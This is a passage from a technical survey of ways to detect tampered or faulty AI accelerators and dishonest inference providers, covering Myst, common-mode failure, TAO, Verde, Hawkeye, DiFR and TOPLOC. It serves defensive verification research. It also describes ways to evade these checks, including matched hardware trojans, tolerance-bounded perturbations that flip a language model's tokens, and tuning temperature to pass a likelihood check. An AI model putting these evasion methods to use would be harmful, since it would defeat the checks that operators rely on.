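In *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security*, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) argue that the cost of diverse copies makes them attractive only for systems such as aircraft and military equipment. Their alternative, TrustGuard, pairs one untrusted processor with a small trusted chip that controls all communication with the outside world. The chip repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases only the output it has verified. It uses the processor's record of the results to check many instructions in parallel. In simulations, TrustGuard reduced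 performance by less than 15 percent. For matrix products, Freivalds' check can verify the results without repeating the arithmetic.

### Myst: one key on three smart cards

Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues built Myst, a device that protects cryptographic keys with 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three (*A Touch of Evil*, 2017). The chips in each group come from different manufacturers. Each chip generates and keeps its own share of the private key, and the key is the sum of the three shares, so no chip ever holds the whole key.

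For example, in arithmetic modulo 101, a key of 15 can be split into the shares 20, 35 and 61. If decrypting a message requires multiplying the key by 4, the chips multiply their shares by 4 and return 80, 39 and 42. These add up to 60, which is 15·4. Pooling the shares of two dishonest chips still leaves all 101 keys possible. Myst does the same with points on an elliptic curve, where the number of possible keys is enormous.

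To create the key, each chip publishes a value derived from its share, and the public key is the sum of these values. A malicious chip that saw the other two values first could choose its own so that the sum matched a key the attacker already knew. To prevent this, every chip must publish a hash of its value before any chip reveals its value.

The key remains secret, and nobody can forge a signature with it, as long as one chip in the group is honest. This holds even if all three are compromised, provided that the attackers don't all cooperate. If each chip is compromised independently with probability p, a group of k chips is secure with probability

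1 − p^k

For p = 1 percent and three chips, the chance of failure is one in a million.

Myst performed up to 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. Decryption took 119 milliseconds, less than 1 percent longer than on one chip, because the three chips in a group work at the same time. But each decryption occupies all three, and Myst's 120 chips could do about 1,000 decryptions per second if they worked separately. Any chip can also block its group by not responding. Mavroudis and colleagues accept this because an unresponsive chip is easier to find and replace than one that secretly leaks data.

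Having each accelerator publish a hash of its answer before either answer is revealed would also be useful when comparing chips. Otherwise a tampered chip could copy the other chip's answer, and a defect in the chip that answered first would go unnoticed.

Splitting the data also works for matrix products, but it only hides the data. An operator can split an input X into two random parts, send each to a different chip, and add the results, since X₁W + X₂W = XW. If one chip adds an error to its part, the sum contains the same error. In Myst, anyone can test a finished signature with the public key, but no such test exists for a neural network's answer. Splitting is also harder for activation functions because they are not linear. ReLU turns 5 into 5, but if 5 is split into 8 and −3 and each chip applies ReLU to its part, the results add up to 8.

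### Common-mode failure

Myst's formula assumes that nothing compromises several chips at once. A common-mode failure, a fault that affects several supposedly independent copies in the same way, would break this assumption. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Suppose again that each of two chips has a 1 percent chance of being compromised. If the risks are independent, both are compromised with probability 1% × 1% = 0.01%. Now let a tenth of each chip's risk come from a shared cause, such as a factory that makes both. The shared cause has a probability of 0.1 percent, which leaves each chip with an independent risk of 0.9 percent. Both are then compromised with probability

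0.1% + 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.11%

This is eleven times the figure for independent chips. A third chip barely helps:

| Share of each chip's risk that is common | Two chips, both compromised | Three chips, all compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Even if only 1 percent of the risk is shared, three chips are about a hundred times more likely to fail together than the formula predicts. Beyond two chips, an operator gains more by reducing the shared risk than by adding copies.

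### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Nobody has measured the shared risk for accelerators, but Knight and Leveson measured something similar for software. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each was run on a million random tests. The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed just under 1 percent of the tests.

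Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once. The programs that failed together often came from different universities.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same error. Two companies designing floating-point circuits could make the same errors for the same reason.

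Knight and Leveson caution that their result applies to one program. It shows that the combined reliability of separately written versions can be much lower than the independence formula predicts, not that such versions are useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failure rates have to be extremely low.

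Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper and that people are experimenting with it again. If one language model wrote the matrix routines for two makes of accelerator, though, both routines might well contain the same mistake.

### What accelerators of different makes share

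Two makes of chip can share an accidental flaw by chance, but sabotage is most likely to affect both if they share a supplier. Different makes of smart card can come from separate factories because, as Mavroudis and colleagues point out, several smart card manufacturers own factories. The most advanced AI accelerators come from far fewer factories, so different makes are more likely to share one.

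TSMC makes the main GPUs of both Nvidia and AMD. Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC 5.4 percent. These shares cover all kinds of chips, but 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* that AI processors were keeping TSMC's advanced production lines full.

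Mavroudis and colleagues note that using chips from several factories but a single designer protects only against tampering during fabrication. Comparing an Nvidia GPU with an AMD GPU instead protects against sabotage inside one of the two design companies, but much less against sabotage at TSMC, which manufactures chips for both. Meta trains some of its content and ad recommendation models on both makes, but still faces this risk.

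High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI accelerator, comes from only three main suppliers. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of the revenue from it, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). The bottom layer of each stack is a logic chip that connects the memory to the GPU. If a trojan there altered stored weights, two makes of GPU with the same memory could compute the same wrong answer even if their own circuits had no fault.

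The accelerator and its memory also have to be joined in one package. TSMC does much of this work too, and *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports rising demand for both its AI chips and its advanced packaging.

Chips of different makes can also share much of their design process. A few companies, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply most chip design software, and a compromised tool could alter the circuits of several customers' chips. Chip designers license ready-made blocks, such as memory interfaces and high-speed links, so competing products can contain the same block. Nvidia's and AMD's compilers, which translate programs into GPU instructions, both build on the open-source LLVM project, so an error in the shared code could produce the same wrong result on both makes even if the hardware works correctly.

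### Triggers and payloads on two designs

If both chips are compromised, a wrong answer passes the comparison only if both produce it for the same input. An attacker at a shared factory would have to modify two different layouts, find space for a trojan in each, and connect it to the right signals. The chips divide matrices into blocks differently, so the same pattern in an image would reach their arithmetic units in a different order. Each trojan would therefore need its own trigger circuit, and both would have to fire on the same input.

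Matching the payloads can be easier. A trojan that sets a result to zero has the same effect on any design. If two trojans like the one in *Evil from Within* substituted the same weights, the chips would agree at every layer, apart from rounding. Comparing every layer is still stricter than comparing only the final answers, because two trojans can corrupt the calculation in completely different ways and still give matching answers if both turn the stop sign into a right-of-way sign.

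Beaumont and colleagues argue that trojans able to defeat such defences must be more complex, which makes them larger and easier to find. This makes an attack harder but, unlike the soundness error of Freivalds' check, does not bound its chance of success.

The operator can also make the two calculations less alike. Beaumont and colleagues describe an earlier system that ran different versions of the same task on different processor cores and compared the results. For a matrix product XW, the operator could put the columns of X and the rows of W into the same secret random order on one chip. In exact arithmetic the product doesn't change, but a trigger set off by a fixed sequence of numbers would probably fire on only one of the chips. This doesn't help against a trigger based on a date or on the total number of operations.

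Reordering the numbers also changes the rounding, which adds to the differences that the checker already has to tolerate between makes.

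## TAO: comparing accelerators that round differently

Two accelerators from different manufacturers, or two generations of Nvidia GPU, will usually give slightly different answers to the same calculation even when both are working correctly. An operator who repeats work on a second chip has to either decide how large a difference to accept or find a way to make the chips agree exactly.

### Why correct chips disagree

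Correct chips disagree because rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with three numbers in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504:

(65504 − 65504) + 1 = 1

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 − 65504 = 0

Near 65,504, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 32 apart. The sum −65,503 therefore rounds to −65,504, and the 1 disappears.

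A GPU divides the sum behind each entry of a matrix product among many threads. Software libraries choose among matrix routines, or kernels, that divide the sum differently, to suit the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same automatic search for the fastest settings on three Nvidia GPUs: an A100 (Ampere generation), an L40S (Ada Lovelace) and an H100 (Hopper). The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. For one shape, a common speed rule cuts each sum into 2 parts on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100, because the chips have different numbers of processing blocks. Results can also depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server handles together. With Nvidia's standard library, the result for one request changed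 at eleven of the twelve batch sizes tested.

The tensor cores also differ. Badash and colleagues worked out their arithmetic by feeding them chosen matrices. For FP16 and bfloat16, a tensor core adds sixteen products to a running total. An Ampere core adds the first eight and then the last eight, while a Hopper core adds all sixteen at once. Before each addition, the core lines the numbers up with the largest and cuts off any digits that no longer fit. If the first product is 65,504, the second is −65,504, the ninth is 0.0001 and the rest are zero, Ampere cancels the two large numbers first and returns 0.0001. Hopper lines everything up with 65,504, loses the 0.0001 and returns 0.

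Such small differences can change the text a language model generates. Cooper and colleagues ran three models in bfloat16 and had them always choose the most probable next token, which should have made the text identical across runs. On 31 to 100 percent of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark, at least two of the three GPUs produced different text.

The simplest way to avoid rounding differences is to compare only GPUs of the same type. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe an inference service that requires this. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, the hashes of the results always matched, but results from an A100 never matched those from an H100. Faulty memory caused some mismatches in early tests until the engineers switched on error correction. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found exact agreement without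 any special settings, provided that the GPU model, software versions, number format and number of GPUs sharing the model stayed the same. *BlockLock* (2026) also promises identical bits only within one GPU architecture. However, using only one type of GPU gives up the protection against common-mode failure that different makes provide.

### TAO's two tolerances

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) designed *TAO* for customers who want to know whether a cloud provider ran the promised model. It accepts rounding differences between accelerators up to a limit. A faulty or tampered GPU would cause the same kind of mismatch as a dishonest provider.

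A challenger reruns the model on another GPU and compares, entry by entry, the outputs of individual operations such as a matrix product or a softmax. Errors therefore can't cancel as they can in a checksum, and the tolerance only has to cover the rounding in one entry instead of a whole row.

TAO has two tolerances for each operation. One comes from theory. A float32 addition changes its result by at most a fraction δ = 2^−24, so the error in a sum of n numbers is at most

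(n − 1)·δ / (1 − (n − 1)·δ) × (|x_1| + |x_2| + … + |x_n|)

Like the traditional checksum tolerances, this is a worst case. If the rounding errors are independent and equally likely to go up or down, most of them cancel, and with a probability of at least 99.93 percent the error is below about

4·δ·√(n − 1) × (|x_1| + |x_2| + … + |x_n|)

For n = 4,096 this limit is 16 times tighter. TAO recalculates the limits for each operation from its actual inputs, because Yao and colleagues consider it impractical to carry limits from one operation to the next in deep networks.

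The other tolerance comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 sample inputs through each model on four Nvidia GPUs (an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100) and recorded how much each operation's output differed between every pair of GPUs. They tripled the largest difference at each percentile to set the limit for that percentile. For example, if an operation's limits are 0.000001 at the median and 0.00001 at the maximum, no entry may differ by more than 0.00001, and at least half must differ by no more than 0.000001. A single badly wrong entry exceeds the limit on the maximum, and an attacker who shifts every entry by the largest permitted amount exceeds the limit on the median.

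For language models, the measured limits are much tighter than the theoretical ones. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, most entries differed between GPUs by 10^−6 to 10^−5, while most of the theoretical limits were between 10^−3 and 10^−2.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Sending every intermediate result to a checker would take far too much data, so TAO uses hashes. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, the list of operations and the measured tolerances. For the weights and the operations, this commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, which is built by hashing each item, then repeatedly hashing pairs of hashes until one remains. Changing any item changes the root, and a short list of hashes can prove that an item belongs to the tree.

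The provider then runs the model and publishes hashes of the input and output. The result stands unless someone objects within a set time. If a challenger's rerun differs by more than the measured tolerance, the two sides search for the cause:

1. The provider splits the list of operations into consecutive pieces and publishes hashes of each piece's inputs and outputs.
2. The challenger recomputes the pieces and names the first one whose output is outside the tolerance. This also means accepting that piece's inputs.
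3. The provider splits the named piece again, and they continue until a single operation remains.

If each round halves the list, a model with 4,096 operations takes twelve rounds. The four models in the tests had 1,000 to 5,000 operations and took 11 to 13 rounds. Splitting the list into twelve or more pieces each round reduced the number of rounds to about three for BERT-large, a model that classifies text. With halving, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once.

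Both sides accept the inputs to the last operation, so judging it takes little computation. If the provider's output is outside the theoretical limit, a proof for that single operation is enough to show it, and the provider loses. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured tolerance. The vote is a stricter test, but it relies on most of the committee being honest.

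### Costs and false alarms

TAO slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3 percent, counting only the settings that make each GPU reproduce its own results. The figure excludes the challenger's rerun and the overhead of computing in float32 instead of the 16-bit formats that language models usually use.

TAO raised no false alarms in 1,000 correct runs of each model, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. The measured limits apply only to GPUs and software like those used in the calibration, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a new device or driver could push correct results outside them. They expect the method to extend to other accelerators, but they tested only Nvidia GPUs. Comparing chips from different companies, such as Nvidia and AMD, would best protect against a trojan in one company's design, but they did not test this.

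### Attacks that stay within the tolerance

Yao and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could change a model's answer without breaking any limit. The attacker knows the model, the input and the tolerances, and can add a small error to the output of each operation. An optimization program adjusts these errors to raise a chosen wrong answer above the right one, and after every step it trims them back to the tolerance. For each input, the researchers sorted the wrong answers into five groups by how far they were behind the right one, and picked a target at random from each. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, as a range across the five groups where they differed:

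| Tolerance that the attacker had to respect | BERT-large | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Measured, but three times looser | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, assuming that errors mostly cancel | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Theoretical, worst case | 15–59% | 0% | 6–13% |

The worst-case limit is too loose to stop an attacker. The zero success rates under the measured tolerance are less reassuring for language models because the targets were so difficult. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before softmax. In Qwen3-8B's easiest group, the target's logit was on average about 18 below the top one, which makes the target tens of millions of times less likely than the top token. The attack reduced this gap by 0.77 on average.

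A sensible attacker would instead promote the second most likely token. Reducing the gap by 0.77 is enough to swap the top two tokens if the first is no more than about twice as likely as the second. Cooper and colleagues found, in other models, that the gap was below 0.1 for about 1 percent of tokens, and that the share of tokens below a given gap grew roughly in proportion to that gap. If that pattern continued up to 0.77, an attacker could change the model's choice at 5 to 13 percent of tokens. This estimate is rough, because Yao and colleagues did not run this attack. The attacker could choose only between plausible tokens, but that may be enough to change a close yes to a no.

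The attacker can have this much effect because the errors are coordinated. In Cooper and colleagues' float32 tests, ordinary rounding differences between GPUs typically changed the gap between the top two tokens by only 0.00002 to 0.00004. Errors across every operation in the model that all pushed towards the same wrong answer changed Qwen3-8B's gap by tens of thousands of times more.

Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a fixed rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens. This would remove the attacker's choice in most close cases, but the attacker could still change whether a token counts as a near tie or a clear win.

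### Making every GPU add in the same order

If every chip adds in the same order and rounds by the same standard, their results can be compared without a tolerance. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library, RepOps, that fixes the order. In a matrix product, only the order of additions within each entry affects the result, so RepOps computes many entries in parallel but adds the terms of each one in sequence. This leaves some of the GPU idle, especially when the matrices are small and there are few entries to compute in parallel.

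RepOps works only in float32, because GPUs follow the floating-point standard less consistently in 16-bit formats. It also covers only single-GPU programs, so it does not yet control the order in which large training runs add gradients across GPUs.

If correct runs produce identical bits, comparing hashes is enough to resolve a dispute. In Verde, a client gives the same training job to two or more providers and compares the hashes of their final models. If the hashes differ, a referee, who may be the client, compares hashes of the checkpoints the providers saved during training. The providers rerun the interval where they first disagree, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this until the referee finds the first training step that differs. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, they rerun less than 6 percent of the training. The referee then compares hashes of every operation's inputs and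 outputs within that step to find the first operation on which the providers disagree.

Sometimes the referee can resolve the dispute from the records alone, for example if one provider ran the wrong operation or started from the wrong weights. If the providers agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee recomputes that one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

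The correct result wins as long as one provider is honest, even if all the others collude. This guarantee is stronger than that of a vote among chips, but it depends on a trustworthy referee. If every provider returns the same wrong answer, no dispute begins.

Cooper and colleagues built a faster set of fixed-order routines, ReproFuse. It reads weights in bfloat16, which halves the memory traffic, and converts them to float32 inside the chip. It uses the CUDA cores, which round identically in all three GPU generations, instead of the tensor cores. How it divides each sum depends only on the shape of the matrices.

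The matrix products were identical on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases. In complete runs of three language models on four benchmarks, only one problem produced different text on different GPUs. That difference came from the attention calculation on the H100, which ReproFuse does not control. Comparing text therefore works almost perfectly, but comparing hashes of the logits doesn't yet, because the gap between the top two logits on the H100 exactly matched the gap on another GPU at only about 10 percent of tokens.

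### Recording which way to round

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets GPUs add numbers in any order and removes the resulting differences afterwards. The trainer computes in float64 and rounds each layer's results to float32. Differences between GPUs start in the last digits of the float64 numbers, so rounding usually removes them.

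Rounding to float32 fails to make two GPUs' results match when a result is close to the midpoint between two float32 numbers. Suppose that stored numbers have one decimal place, and that the trainer's GPU computes 0.2499 while the GPU of an auditor repeating the training computes 0.2501. The first rounds to 0.2 and the second to 0.3. The trainer therefore records "down" in a log, and the auditor follows it and rounds 0.2501 to 0.2. The trainer records no direction for results far from a midpoint. If the trainer computes 0.2001 and the auditor 0.1999, both round to 0.2 without the log, and the instruction "down" would make the auditor round 0.1999 to 0.1.

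Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, on three types of Nvidia GPU. The trainer and auditor finished with identical weights for every pairing of GPU types. The logs are large because the trainer does not know which entries the auditor will need. ResNet-50's compressed log takes 96 megabytes per training step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run, but the auditor needed only about 25 entries per step. If the final weights differ, a binary search through hashes of saved weights finds where the two runs diverged.

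The auditor copies the rounding directions recorded in the log, which gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer can't use this freedom to insert a chosen backdoor, because each choice changes a number by only one rounding step. They also found that GPU differences change the weights much less than shuffling the training data does. But 25 choices per step add up to about two million over the ResNet-50 run, and they leave the effect of malicious choices as an open question. Their correction rule uses only the auditor's value and the recorded direction, so an auditor should also check that the value is close to a midpoint.

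### Emulating a GPU on another processor

Hawkeye leaves the GPU's work unchanged and reproduces its arithmetic on a CPU. Badash and colleagues first had to measure details of the arithmetic that Nvidia does not publish. To find a tensor core's internal precision, they had it add two products that cancel, 1 and −1, and a third that they made smaller and smaller. On an Ampere GPU, the third product survived down to 2^−24 and disappeared below that. They used other tests to find how the core groups its additions and which way it rounds.

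The resulting emulator matched real GPUs bit for bit in 100,000 random products of 16 by 16 matrices. It covers Ampere, Lovelace and Hopper GPUs, and both FP16 and bfloat16. But it handles only matrix products, and Badash and colleagues have not yet used it to check a complete model. They compared it with kernels they had written themselves. To check Nvidia's closed-source kernels, the emulator would also have to reproduce the order in which those kernels send numbers to the tensor cores.

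### Exactness against speed

The methods differ in what they cover and in who bears the cost:

| Method | Hardware tested | Coverage | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type (EigenAI) | H100 | Inference | 2–5% for matrix routines |
| TAO | Four Nvidia GPUs | Inference in float32, within a tolerance | 0.3%, plus the challenger's rerun |
| RepOps | T4, RTX 3090, A100 | Inference and training in float32 on one GPU | 58–374% for models with 66 million to 8 billion parameters |
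| ReproFuse | A100, L40S, H100 | Matrix products with the weights, during inference | Matrix routines typically take 2.4 times as long as on tensor cores when generating text, 5.6 times when reading a prompt |
| Rounding log | A40, Titan XP, RTX 2080 Ti | Training of small models in float64 | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Hawkeye | Ampere, Lovelace and Hopper GPUs | Matrix products | None for the GPU; 41–53 seconds for the checker per 4,096 by 4,096 product |

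Exact comparison rejects even a single-bit change, so an attacker has no margin to exploit if the checker is honest, though the rounding log is a partial exception. It also slows the computation or limits the operator's choice of hardware. TAO keeps the GPU's ordinary kernels and tolerates different chips, but its safety depends on how much an attacker can achieve within the tolerance, which has to be measured separately for each model, against the attacker's easiest targets.

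Hawkeye would be most useful at the end of a dispute. At its rated speed, an H100 finishes a 4,096 by 4,096 product in a fraction of a millisecond, so the emulator is more than 100,000 times slower, too slow to emulate a whole model. But a referee who has narrowed a dispute to one product needs to run the emulator only once, and recomputing a single disputed row would take about 12 milliseconds. The referee's processor can also come from a different manufacturer than the GPU, so a trojan in the GPU would not affect it.

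## Re-running a random sample of the work

An operator who can't repeat all of the work on a second chip can repeat a random sample and treat matching results as evidence about the rest. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how many results are wrong.

### The chance of catching an error

Suppose the operator re-runs each computation with probability s, chosen independently each time, and that a re-run always exposes a wrong result. One wrong result escapes with probability 1 − s. If m results are wrong, all of them escape with probability (1 − s)^m, so the chance of catching at least one is

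1 − (1 − s)^m

| Wrong results (m) | Re-run 0.1% of the work | Re-run 1% | Re-run 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99.997% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

When a random fraction s of the work is re-run, a 95 percent chance of detection requires about 3/s wrong results. Sampling therefore works well against recurring defects, though it is slow to catch the rarest ones, such as those in the ByteDance GPUs that failed about once in a hundred million replays. It works badly against a trojan that fires only once. Re-running 1 percent of the work misses such a trojan 99 times out of 100, and a 95 percent chance of catching it requires re-running 95 percent of the work.

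Here m counts the units that the operator samples, however many wrong numbers each contains. If the operator samples whole answers from a language model, an answer with 300 wrong words counts as one.

A re-run can also miss an error, because the comparison has to allow for rounding. If a re-run exposes a wrong result with probability d, the chance of detecting at least one of m wrong results is 1 − (1 − s·d)^m, where s is the probability that a given result is re-run. With s = 1 percent and 100 wrong results, lowering d from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of detection from 63 percent to under 10 percent.

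### When a re-run exposes a trojan

A re-run can only expose a trojan that was triggered in the sampled work. If the trigger is a pattern in the data, the recorded input must contain that pattern. Re-running is still easier than searching a chip for hidden circuitry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check each other's use of AI chips, makes this point about software backdoors, noting that the checker only has to find those that activated on the inputs at hand, not dormant ones.

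The recorded computation must also start from a correct state. If a trojan corrupted a model's weights at step 500 of training, repeating step 900 from the saved weights reproduces the recorded result, because both runs start from the same wrong weights.

Whether the second chip has the same trojan matters most when the trigger is in the data. A clean chip computes the right answer whatever set off the trojan, so the results differ. For a second chip with the same trojan, the outcome depends on the trigger:

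| Trigger | Re-run on a chip with the same trojan |
|---|---|
| A pattern in the input | Both results are wrong in the same way, so they agree |
| A short period, such as one particular hour | A later re-run gives the right answer, so the results differ |
| Any time after a certain date | The trojan is active in both runs, so the results agree |
| A count of operations since the chip started | The counts will rarely match, so the results usually differ |
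| A sequence of earlier inputs | The results differ unless the re-run repeats the whole sequence |

Trojans whose triggers a replay doesn't reproduce are therefore easier to detect but harder to diagnose. When engineers repeat the work on the original chip to find the fault, the chip returns the right answer, as it would after an error caused by a stray particle of radiation. An operator who dismisses errors that don't recur would dismiss the trojan's errors too.

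The trojan's designer must not be able to predict the sample. If the operator re-runs every hundredth batch, a trojan with a counter can corrupt the other 99. The operator should draw the sample after the chip has returned its results, just as Slalom keeps its random vector secret until the GPU has finished computing. Re-running on the same chip is riskier, because even a trojan set off by a time or a counter could reproduce its earlier error if it detected the repeated input.

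### DiFR: checking generated text against a re-run

Re-running a language model to check its output is faster than generating that output the first time. The server has to generate tokens one at a time, but a checker who already has the text can process all its tokens together. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, this often gives three to five times the throughput.

Re-running a language model may not reproduce its output, because models usually pick tokens partly at random and rounding differs between GPUs. DiFR handles the randomness by having the server and the checker use the same random seed. A common sampling method adds a random number, scaled by the temperature (a setting that controls how random the text is), to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. With a shared seed, the server and checker add the same random numbers, so only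 the logits can differ.

For example, suppose that three tokens have these totals at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The checker expects B. The score for this token is 0 if the server reported B, 1.9 − 1.7 = 0.2 if it reported A, and 1.6 if it reported C. Rounding can swap two tokens whose totals are nearly equal, but the resulting score is tiny. The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with the range found in correct runs. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in correct runs.

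The shared seed makes the check hard to fool. A simpler check needs no seed and measures only how likely the text is, on average, under the checker's model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a degraded model until the average matched the expected value. The same adjustment did not defeat DiFR.

The tests of DiFR covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and used about a million tokens per set-up. The correct runs used different GPUs and different numbers of GPUs. The faulty ones used the wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, weights stored in 4 bits instead of 16, or an 8-bit format for the attention data that the model keeps for later tokens. The table shows results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as a form of the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It counts only thresholds that flag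 at most 1 percent of correct batches.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit attention data | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The checker could not detect the change in temperature because the differences between correct GPUs were just as large. When it used the same type of GPU and the same software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

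A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal activations. The server multiplies a vector of several thousand activations by a random matrix that shrinks it to, say, 8 or 32 numbers, and sends these along with the text. The checker does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two short vectors. Activations reveal a difference even when both sides pick the same token, so the checker needs far fewer tokens. On the same model and scale, two tokens gave 0.99 for 4-bit weights, and 16 gave 0.998 for the 8-bit attention data. The method doesn't detect a wrong seed or temperature, because it doesn't check how the server picked its tokens.

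Karvonen and colleagues also checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness, so they needed no shared seed. Two of the companies with high scores used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the hardware or the company is at fault. A dishonest company could also pass this test by serving the full model only when the temperature is zero.

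### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) had already used activations in a similar way. At every 32nd token, it records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. Large values are the least sensitive to rounding, while values near zero often result from two large numbers cancelling and can differ completely between GPUs.

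To save space, TOPLOC stores a polynomial that passes through the 128 points. For example, if position 3 holds the value 5 and position 7 holds 13, both points lie on the line 2x − 1, so the two coefficients 2 and −1 can replace all four numbers. TOPLOC does this in modular arithmetic, which is exact. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the full activations. The checker finds the 128 largest values in its own run, evaluates the polynomial at their positions and compares the results. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent, or if the fraction bits differ too much.

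Across different GPUs and attention routines, correct runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. When Ong and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompt, one only four tokens long, at least 67 exponents mismatched. Running a different model changed nearly all the exponents. TOPLOC classified every case correctly, but Ong and colleagues caution that the gap between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic is small and that slight changes to a model would be much harder to detect. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect reduced precision. Even with thresholds fitted to each case, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to detect 8-bit attention data reliably when the server and checker used different GPUs, while Activation-DiFR needed 7.25.

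*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check text generated on strangers' GPUs for training a reasoning model. Validators check randomly chosen batches, and providers receive a reward for valid ones and a penalty for invalid ones. If validators check a fraction s of batches, and a provider gains g from an undetected fake and loses F when caught, faking loses money on average once s·F exceeds (1 − s)·g. With 1 percent sampling, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. This can deter a provider who wants to be paid, but not someone who planted a trojan in the provider's GPUs, because that person neither earns the reward nor pays the penalty.

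### Persistent changes and a single corruption

DiFR and TOPLOC target changes that affect every answer a little, so a few thousand tokens from any of the provider's answers are a fair sample of all its work. A targeted corruption may affect only one answer in a million, and to catch it the checker must both sample that answer and recognise the error.

Karvonen and colleagues came closest to this with a simulated bug that ignored the model's scores for 1 percent of tokens and picked at random among the most likely ones. When the bug chose between the top two tokens of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test's average score did not reveal it. Using only the most extreme test scores detected it perfectly in batches of 10,000 tokens. But such a batch contains about 100 affected tokens, and an attacker may need to change only one.

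One changed token leaves very little evidence. The checker feeds the server's output into its own model, so after the wrong token both models continue from the same text and their predictions match again. If the wrong token is so unlikely that the checker's sampling rules exclude it, it gets the maximum score. But correct runs of Llama 3.1 8B also produced an excluded token about once in every 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so a correct batch of 10,000 would contain four or five with the same score. For Qwen3-30B-A3B running on a different type of GPU from the checker's, there would be about eleven. Averaging the scores therefore won't find the wrong token. The checker could instead look at how unlikely each excluded token was, since those from correct runs were presumably only just excluded.

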